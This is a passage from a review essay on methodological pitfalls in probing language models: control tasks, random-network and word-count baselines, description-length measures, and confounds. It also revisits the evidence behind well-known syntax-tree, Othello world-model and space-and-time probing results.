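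Joshi and colleagues answer that interpretability results increasingly inform decisions about safety, and that the people who use them, such as a reader who skims the abstract or a policymaker who cites the paper, may not share the field's conventions. This is a good reason to care about wording, but the audit has no evidence about how such readers understand it. The language models followed instructions that told them how strong a claim "encodes" makes. A fairly easy test, which neither audit ran, would be to show people two versions of an abstract, one with "encodes" and one with "can be decoded from", and ask them whether the model uses the information.

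The shorthand may also cause trouble among specialists. Joshi and colleagues thought hard about what these verbs mean, but their paper still puts "encodes" on three different steps of the ladder. That mistake suggests the field has not settled on one meaning for the word.

### Checklists and disclosure

Both papers propose a remedy. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has seven items, and filling it in for the maze probe shows how it works:

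| Item | Entry for the maze probe |
|---|---|
| What I am measuring | How accurately a linear probe predicts the move GPT-OSS-20B gives when interrupted |
| Evidence my method provides | Association |
| Evidence my claim requires | Association, for "the next move is decodable" |
| Does the method reach the claim? | Yes; for "the model uses this information to choose its move", no |
| Alternatives not ruled out | The model may be guessing when forced to answer |
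| What I varied to test robustness | Dropped positions close to a direction word |
| Where the result applies, and not beyond | Small grid mazes |

If a method is too weak to support a claim, the author has to add an intervention or choose weaker words. For probes, the checklist's item on alternatives may be the most useful, because it covers confounds, which the ladder leaves out. Under that item, someone who builds a truth probe might have to write "the probe may track likelihood". The checklist has to treat "encodes" consistently before authors can rely on it to compare method and claim.

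Lin and Liu want conferences to add a disclosure norm to their submission checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal or only an association. For a causal claim, they would also name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what finding would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Lin and Liu base the norm on econometrics, where authors are expected to set out the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that others can challenge them. They acknowledge that this practice did not end disputes in that field.

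For an ordinary probing study, the norm would amount to one sentence in the abstract saying that the result is an association. That sentence takes almost no effort to write and would be hard for a journalist or a later researcher to miss. Lin and Liu use the same point to answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and shouldn't have to meet the standards of causal science. They say that authors who make no causal claims can describe their results in non-causal terms and skip the norm's other requirements. They answer the objection that formal disclosure is premature by saying that they only ask authors to state what their own experiments already assume, and don't impose any particular causal framework.

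They also consider the worry that authors would paste in stock paragraphs, and suggest that reviewers should learn to tell a real assumption from a perfunctory one. That depends on reviewers having the time and inclination. The worry seems justified, since "The probe may track a confound" could easily become boilerplate that readers skip. Naming the confound and specifying what result would reveal it would be harder to fake.

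In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability has no standard system for auditing experiments. They say many of the field's findings go underused in areas such as medical AI because the people who would rely on them can't certify that they are valid. They propose that the field develop shared auditing guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing. Such guidelines could at least settle how strong a claim researchers are making when they say a model "encodes" a property.

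## Is the information in the model or in the probe?

A claim that a model "encodes" something is a claim about the model, but a probe is a trained classifier and can learn things on its own. Suppose a probe predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb from the activation at that word. The model may have computed the word's role in the sentence, and the probe may be reading the result. Or the activation may only identify the word, and the probe may have memorised from its training data that "table" is usually a noun. The probe's accuracy would be much the same in both cases.

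### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could be memorising. They studied probes that tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then built a control task from the same sentences:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags coming up more often, as they do in the real data.
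3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on new sentences.

If "dog" happens to draw "adverb", it counts as an adverb everywhere. Grammar is no help here, so a probe has to identify the word and recall its tag. It can still score well on new sentences, because most of their words also appear in the training data. Hewitt and Liang define

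selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags and more than 20 points more accurate on the random ones. Its accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo because the probe could easily have memorised them, though these results don't prove that it did. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and more than tripled its selectivity.

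Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels can prevent false findings. *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a 2026 study of six models, tested whether a multilayer probe could recover the answer in a task about the colours of objects. The probe's accuracy, counting any right answer among its top ten guesses, was at least 0.82 in every model. But there were only about eight colours, and a probe trained on random labels did as well or better (0.882 against 0.824 in one Llama model). The study therefore didn't report the colours as decodable.

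High selectivity shows only that memorising words can't account for the probe's whole score. The probe could still be reading some other property that correlates with the label. Barez and colleagues claim more than this in their survey, where they write that high selectivity shows the probe succeeds "because the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

### Whose memory is it?

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe itself could learn a control task, so that accuracy on it would measure the probe and not the model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this. In place of a separate classifier, they used a prompt. GPT-2 received a sentence and the word to tag, preceded by 200 trained vectors, and had to answer with a tag. They compared this with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights:

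| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |

The prompt has the worst selectivity of the three methods, but it seems the best when judged by the untrained network, where it learned almost nothing beyond guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by pointing out that all three methods did much worse on the random tags when the network was untrained. Control accuracy should have stayed about the same if it measured only the probe, so it also depends on how easily words can be identified from the activations.

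The prompt's results are hard to interpret because its 200 vectors change the computation inside GPT-2, and a network with random weights may have little for them to steer. But the two ordinary probes also show the drop, and so do Hewitt and Liang's figures. Their linear probe scores 71.2% on the random tags at ELMo's first layer and about 65% at its second. They used this difference to suggest that accuracy on the real tags was slightly higher at the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) simply because the probe could identify words more easily there.

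Selectivity can therefore change because the model changed, even if the property is as decodable as before. For example, if words become easier to identify during training, selectivity could fall while accuracy on the real task rises. This matters for work such as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, in which Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) follow selectivity through 19 stages of training in two models. They sensibly compare it with the raw scores as well.

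### Untrained networks and a dead salmon

Another baseline is to train the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. Hewitt and Liang put random recurrent layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer. Random layers mix their input but keep information about it, so a probe can still recover the word and something about its neighbours.

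*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely test their findings against networks like these. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional content. A scan covers so many places that some will pass a significance test by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

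The paper reproduces the mistake in a version of BERT with random weights. Some of its many measurements of the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated (*p* < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. As the paper acknowledges, a standard correction would remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the random network also classified the reviews better than chance. The salmon is a poor analogy for that result because the random network holds a scrambled copy of the review, including any words like "awful", while the dead fish's brain held no information about the photographs.

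The proposed remedy is to replace chance with a more demanding comparison. A researcher creates *B* randomised versions of the network, trains the probe on each, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper tries the test with 100 random networks on three properties:

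- **Sentiment.** Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better.
- **Latitude and longitude of places.** Here the random versions of a small Pythia model kept its trained word vectors. These alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45 (the share of the variation that the probe explains). Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers clearly beat them.

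The sentiment result shows that "better than chance" was the wrong standard. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the test used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. The paper also overstates its case when it says that fully random comparison networks rule out dead-salmon artefacts. At the 5% level, about one in twenty tests will give a positive result when there is no real effect, and testing every layer separately gives many chances for such an error. The salmon study went wrong in the same way.

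Besides fully random weights, the paper recommends alternatives such as randomising a single block of the network, using a partly trained version, or shuffling the labels. Each tests something different, so the paper also recommends that authors report which one they used. Some need very little compute because they involve no retraining and at most one extra pass through the model.

### Everything is already in the sentence

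Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, explain why untrained networks do so well. Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the activations it produces, and *T* some property of the sentence, such as its grammar. The mutual information I(*T*; *R*) measures how much knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*. Since the network computes *R* from *S* alone, *R* can't contain anything about *T* that *S* lacks:

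I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*)

If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a safe assumption with long vectors of real numbers, someone could in principle recover the sentence *S* from its activations *R*. Then no information is lost either, and the two sides are equal.

In this strict sense, a model's activations "contain information about" every property of the text, whether or not training taught the model anything. An encrypted novel contains its plot in the same way. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can, because a weak one will underestimate it. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

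They also criticise control tasks. The best possible probe for random tags is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, but memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They prefer to compare the activations with the output of a "control function" applied to them, such as one that discards the context and keeps only the word. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was always under 9%. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most about 12%. The disagreement with Hewitt and Liang may be smaller than it looks, since Belinkov reports that later work found the two kinds of control almost equivalent.

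Some of the measured gains were negative. In theory, adding context can't remove information, so the probes had evidently failed to extract all of it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore suggest that future work should study how easy information is to extract, although they don't offer a measure. Ease of extraction seems the right thing to study for most claims about what a model represents, because a later layer can do only limited processing on an earlier layer's output and may be unable to use information that only an elaborate decoder could recover.

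### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed such a measure. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.015 bits at 99%.

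Bob needs the probe too. In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without one, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each for 45 tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ labels in the first batch, the total is

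*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next batch of labels | their activations, probe trained so far)

The total is small if the probe learns the task from few examples. In a second version, Alice also sends the probe's weights, so a more complicated probe adds more to the total. The two versions give similar results.

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real | Code length, random |
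|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity was negative. But the random tags took far more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. On the word vectors, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten needed a longer code for them.

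Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when its layers had random weights, while the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Code length is therefore better evidence that training made a property more accessible, but there is no set length at which a property starts to count as "encoded".

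### Could a word count do it?

The sentence already contains the information, so the simplest alternative to a probe is a classifier that takes the sentence itself as input. Researchers often use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones, followed by logistic regression. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also compares a probe that flags unsafe prompts with a cruder baseline that uses only the number of characters.

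These baselines can change how impressive a result looks. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text expressed. The same probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%, about the same as chance, while TF-IDF got 54.6% without using the model. The probe's gain was 53 points over the shuffled-label baseline but only nine over TF-IDF.

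The shuffled labels were a much weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag, and the same words recur in the test sentences, so a probe that memorises the tags will score well. When labels are shuffled among whole texts, even a probe that had memorised every training example would score about 10% on the test set, because the test texts are new. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of sentences. Most properties of interest for safety, such as refusal or deception, are properties of sentences or longer passages.

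*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark, calls for two controls when a property is defined by the difference between two sets of examples. These are a task with random labels and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences between the sets. The second control is especially important for properties with a distinctive vocabulary. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks.

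In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model only to the extent that it beats the best of four such baselines. The probes read the activation just before the model starts answering a factual question. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the answer would be correct beat its best baseline by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the variation between test sets. A probe for whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer beat its best baseline by 7.4 points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B.

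This was a strict test, because one of the baselines also received each question's category, including how hard Kazei expected the question to be. A model could contain real information about which questions it would get wrong, but if that information mostly matched the categories, a probe that read it would barely beat this baseline. Some correctness probes still passed. On two other sets of questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points.

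Another approach is to choose test cases in which the surface cues mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 such queries, the probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text classifiers. This is good evidence that the probes rely on more than the cues those three classifiers detect, but a stronger classifier might do better. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe, so outperforming a word-count baseline shows only that the model has computed something beyond word counts.

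### Controls for a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) shows how researchers can adapt control tasks to a specific worry. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activation at every token of the reasoning. They then asked each question again, telling the model to answer immediately, and copied one saved activation into the end of the prompt. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

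Earlier work had found that activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting how far along the model was and predicting the usual success rate for that point. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to check this.

The origin control gives every activation at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by reading the position. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position in different questions. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer say anything about a particular question. Selectivity here is the real probe's AUROC minus the control's:

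| Model | Real probe | Origin control | Within-position control | Origin selectivity | Within-position selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

Predicting from the success rate at each position gives an AUROC of only about 0.55, so position explains little of the result. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 model-task combinations, though sometimes only slightly. For Qwen on a causal judgement task, the real probe scored 0.524, within-position selectivity was 0.042, and origin selectivity was slightly negative.

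These controls are more informative than a generic shuffle because they test a particular alternative explanation, but they don't rule out others. The probe might be detecting which word the model had just written, or signs that a question is easy. Testing on new questions keeps the probe from scoring well by memorising the old ones, but it could still do so by detecting which questions are easy.

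### A confound in the activations

None of the standard controls will detect a confound that the trained model represents. Suppose we train a probe for good service on restaurant reviews, and restaurants with good service usually have good food. The model's activations probably represent both. A probe that responds partly to food isn't memorising, so it can have high selectivity. It can beat an untrained network and a word count, because the trained model represents the reviewer's opinion of the food better than either does. Its codelength can also be short, because that opinion is easy to read from the activations.

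Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows that a probe can respond to a confound and still rank examples perfectly, even on examples where the confound and the target have different values. For a given review, *T* is 1 if the service is good and 0 if it is bad, and *N* is defined the same way for food. One probe computes *T* and another computes *T* + 0.5*N*. The second scores reviews with bad service 0 or 0.5 and reviews with good service 1 or 1.5. Both probes rank every good-service review above every bad-service one, so both have an AUROC of 1, but only the second probe's score depends on the food.

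Klein trained many linear probes on reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time, then tested them on pairs of reviews in which a person had rewritten what the review said about the food and left the service alone. Among probes of Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent AUROC, the rewrite moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. In another dataset, the scores of probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses shifted by 9% to 42% of the gap when a language model changed the gender of the person in the biography. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to these changes, and the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

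The problem came mainly from the training data. Writing in the first person has nothing to do with whether a product review is positive, but probes relied on first-person writing when Klein selected training examples that made the two go together. Balancing the examples removed most of the systematic effect.

Balancing the data requires labels for the confound, and so do Klein's other two remedies. One is to remove the confound's direction from the activations before training, and the other is to choose the probe that does best on examples where the confound and the target disagree. Together, they reduced the effect of gender on the Qwen occupation probe from 22% of the gap to 3%, with almost no loss of AUROC. But someone has to think of the confound first. For example, Klein examined food as a confound in the restaurant reviews, but a service probe that ignores the food might still respond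 to the prices.

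## Did probes find grammar and world models in language models?

Researchers who probe for broad concepts, such as grammar or knowledge of the world, may not learn which confounds matter until others have cited their results for years. Some of the best-known probing results are now old enough that we can see how the original claims held up in later tests.

### Parse trees in BERT

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" comes right before "was", but the chef was out of food, not the store. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away.

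Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between a model's activations follow these steps. Their structural probe is a matrix *B*, trained so that for every pair of words *i* and *j* in a sentence

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between *i* and *j* in the tree

Joining the words with the set of links that has the smallest total predicted distance produces a tree. The score, called UUAS, is the percentage of the true tree's links that this tree contains.

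| What supplies the tree | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to its neighbour, with no model | 48.9 |
| Probe on ELMo's word vectors plus a random layer | 59.8 |
| Probe on ELMo's first layer | 77.0 |
| Probe on BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

BERT's lead over the random layer is large, so the probe did not simply learn to parse by itself. The abstract takes this as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". The discussion is narrower, saying that the study tests only one strict hypothesis about distances. Hewitt's blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, is more careful still and says that a probe can't show whether a model learned some phenomenon, only whether the model encodes it in a form the probe can extract.

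Others described Hewitt and Manning's result in stronger terms. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) quote a 2020 paper that credits the pair with finding "impressive degrees of syntactic structure", and add that the original was more reserved. That seems a little generous to Hewitt and Manning, who also wrote that capturing most of the tree annotation "implies an understanding of English syntactic structure". Their probe could not show such an understanding.

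Hall Maudslay and Cotterell suspected that the probes were using meaning as well as grammar. If a sentence contains "chef" and "food", a probe can predict much about how they relate without parsing the sentence. To remove this help, they replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary test sentences with invented words of the same grammatical type, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky", which left the correct parse trees unchanged. They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both versions.

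Every probe did worse on the nonsense sentences. For one design, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although BERT still beat a baseline of simple word vectors with position information by 20.4 points. Hewitt and Manning's own design was scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, a loss of 53%, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

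These results show that the probes relied partly on meaning, but not how much grammar BERT knows. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell explicitly decline to draw a conclusion about that. A probe trained on ordinary text has no reason to ignore helpful cues from meaning, even if the model also has a clean representation of the syntax tree. The model may also parse the invented words badly because they are new to it.

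### Do the trees matter to the model?

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found a second shortcut when they tested structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes tended to link words that were close together, and putting a few adverbs between a subject and its verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. For the most deeply nested links, the trained probe did no better than raw distances between activations, though overall it still beat the baselines easily.

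They also found that accuracy barely depended on how predictable a word was in its context. This doesn't contradict the nonsense-word result, because an unexpected real word still has a meaning that the probe can use, while an invented word doesn't.

Hewitt and Manning suggested that tree distances could explain why models make verbs agree with their subjects, since the subject is closer to the verb in the tree than any distracting noun is. Manning later worked with Agarwal, Jian and colleagues to test how well probe scores predict this kind of behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), they trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models and compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

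Across the whole benchmark, none of the probes predicted which models would do better. The structural probe's scores explained about 5% of the variation, and the relationship was not statistically significant. One of the 13 grammatical phenomena showed a significant correlation, for two of the probes. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe on word similarity rather than sentence structure, and it too correlated strongly with one phenomenon. For individual sentences in some of the hardest sets, they checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success at this matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40–60% of the time.

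Comparing models is a fairly blunt test, because a model could use its tree distances all the time and probe scores might still fail to explain why it does slightly better than another model on BLiMP. The sentence-level result is harder to dismiss. However, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used probes to edit BERT's activations towards one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and the predictions of some BERT-based models changed accordingly. So there is some causal evidence that models use something like tree distance, but little reason to treat a high UUAS as a measure of how well a model handles grammar.

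Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies and concluded that language models handle parts of speech and agreement well. Performance is weaker and more variable where grammar interacts with meaning, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" is the object of "find". Probing also became less common among the review's studies of BERT-like models, falling from 24 studies in 2022 to 9 in 2023.

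Many researchers now intervene on models instead, but meaning affects those results too. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes a method that searches for a direction that, when replaced, makes a model respond as if it had been given a different sentence. In earlier work on sentences like the one about Brett, such interventions had stronger effects when the subjects of the two sentences were both animate or both inanimate. If the direction carried only grammar, whether the subjects matched in animacy should make no difference.

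Recent papers overstate the 2019 paper's results both in support of probing and in criticism of it. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) opens by saying that structural probing "has established" that language models encode syntactic structure. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite Hewitt and Manning, along with an earlier study, for the claim that probes recover information "with high accuracy" from randomised embeddings. But the random layer in Hewitt and Manning's experiment scored 59.8 against BERT's 82.5, and they presented this gap as evidence that the trees were absent from the baseline.

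### The classical pipeline

Older language software tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow the same order.

One of their methods was to train a series of probes for each task, the first with access only to the word vectors and each later one with access to one more layer of BERT. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, the "expected layer" for the task is

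E = Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

They also let a single probe weight all the layers and calculated the average layer it relied on. By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles and coreference.

The order of these averages can be misleading if a task mixes easy and hard examples. Suppose half the improvement on task A comes at layer 1, from easy examples, and half at layer 9, from hard ones, while all the improvement on task B comes at layer 6. The expected layers are 5 and 6, so A appears to come before B, even though B's improvement comes three layers before the hard half of A's. This could happen in practice, because Tenney and colleagues found that most examples of many tasks could be classified very early, which they attributed to "heuristic shortcuts".

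The abstract, for example, lists name recognition as the third stage, between parsing and semantic roles, but the results section leaves it out of the consistent ordering. That section reports that the probe could already classify many names at layer 1, while others needed many more layers.

Tenney and colleagues included good caveats. They call the work exploratory and write that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". They also show that individual sentences can depart from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label Toronto as a place and switch to an organisation only after labelling it as the thing being smoked. None of these caveats appear in the title, and the abstract uses causal language, describing the layers as "responsible for" each step.

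Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this result and a similar one from another group. They concluded that the claimed separation into stages "lacks conclusive empirical support". They built a probe that could weight positions in the sentence as well as layers, compared results across training rounds and random seeds, and found regularities that they considered stronger than the ordering by layer. They still thought that BERT's structure had a linguistic basis, but that depth alone could not explain it.

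A weaker version of the claim has survived. According to Graichen and colleagues, earlier reviews agree that models hold much of their syntactic information in the middle layers. This describes where a probe works best, and it could be true even if the layers don't carry out successive steps of an analysis.

### A board that nobody showed the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Trapping a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the player's own colour, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on move lists from 20 million randomly generated games. The training data did not include the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

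They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe misclassified about 20% of squares at best. A probe with one hidden layer had an error of 1.7% on the trained model and 26.2% on a copy with random weights. This difference suggests that the low error was mostly due to what the model learned in training, but a nonlinear probe might still have been computing the board state from simpler information.

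The interventions were more convincing. Li's group changed the activations until the probe classified one square differently, then let the model continue. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones as errors. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that cannot arise in a legal game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised the right moves for those boards.

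Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, proposed that the linear probe failed because it was trained to predict the wrong property. The model predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so it would be simpler for the model to track which discs belong to the player about to move rather than their colour.

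A small calculation shows why this would defeat a linear probe. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign:

| *m* | *t* | Colour | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* |
| −1 | −1 | Black | −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* |
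| 1 | −1 | White | *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* |
| −1 | 1 | White | −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* |

A perfect linear probe would need positive scores in both black rows and negative scores in both white rows. The two black scores add up to 2*b*, and so do the two white scores, so no choice of weights can work because 2*b* would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with a hidden layer can combine *m* and *t* to classify all four rows correctly. A linear probe for "mine" or "yours" only has to read *m*.

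When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares this way, their linear probes reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers also added a square's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board about as reliably as with the earlier, more complicated edits.

This is a good example of a justified relabelling. The new name led the researchers to a new prediction, that a linear probe would work, and they confirmed it with new probes and interventions. "Mine" and "yours" better describe what the model tracks, but the old name was not exactly wrong, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other.

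### How good is the model's world model?

A representation of the board is only part of what people usually mean by a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's predictions are consistent with any single set of rules. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should distinguish them by some continuation that is legal in only one.

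The Othello model trained on random games did well on these tests, but a similar model trained on championship games did badly. This makes sense because experts play only a small selection of the legal moves, so their games contain much less information about the rules.

The most worrying result came from a study of models trained on taxi routes through New York. The models nearly always suggested legal turns, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection from their activations. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it included physically impossible streets. The models also performed badly when they were forced to take detours. A probe can therefore recover location accurately even when the model's implied map is badly incoherent.

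Later work supports both sides. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, so the finding doesn't depend on one small network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to reconstruct whole boards. When the models got a board wrong, the wrong board often had the same legal next moves as the right one. This suggests that the models track the board mainly as far as it matters for predicting the next move, the task they were trained on.

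The claim that the model represents the board, and uses that representation to choose moves, has held up well. It is less clear that networks trained to predict sequences generally learn an accurate model of whatever produced those sequences.

### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark made a similar claim about ordinary language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For places around the world, probes on the largest model explained about 91% of the variation in location. Probes also predicted when historical figures had died and when artworks and news stories had appeared.

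The abstract changed between the first version, posted in October 2023, and the one published at the ICLR conference in 2024:

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative to "superficial statistics" | A coherent model of the process that generates the data, "a world model" | More coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world |
| The conclusion | Models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models" | Models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", with more investigation needed |

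The sentences in between, which report the findings, stayed the same. Gurnee and Tegmark withdrew their strongest interpretation of those findings. They deserve credit for this, although many people had already read and discussed the first version by the time the paper came out.

The weaker wording fits the evidence better. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), had already shown that probes could recover rough coordinates from modest models. It probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the locations of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, good enough to find the right continent but not much more.

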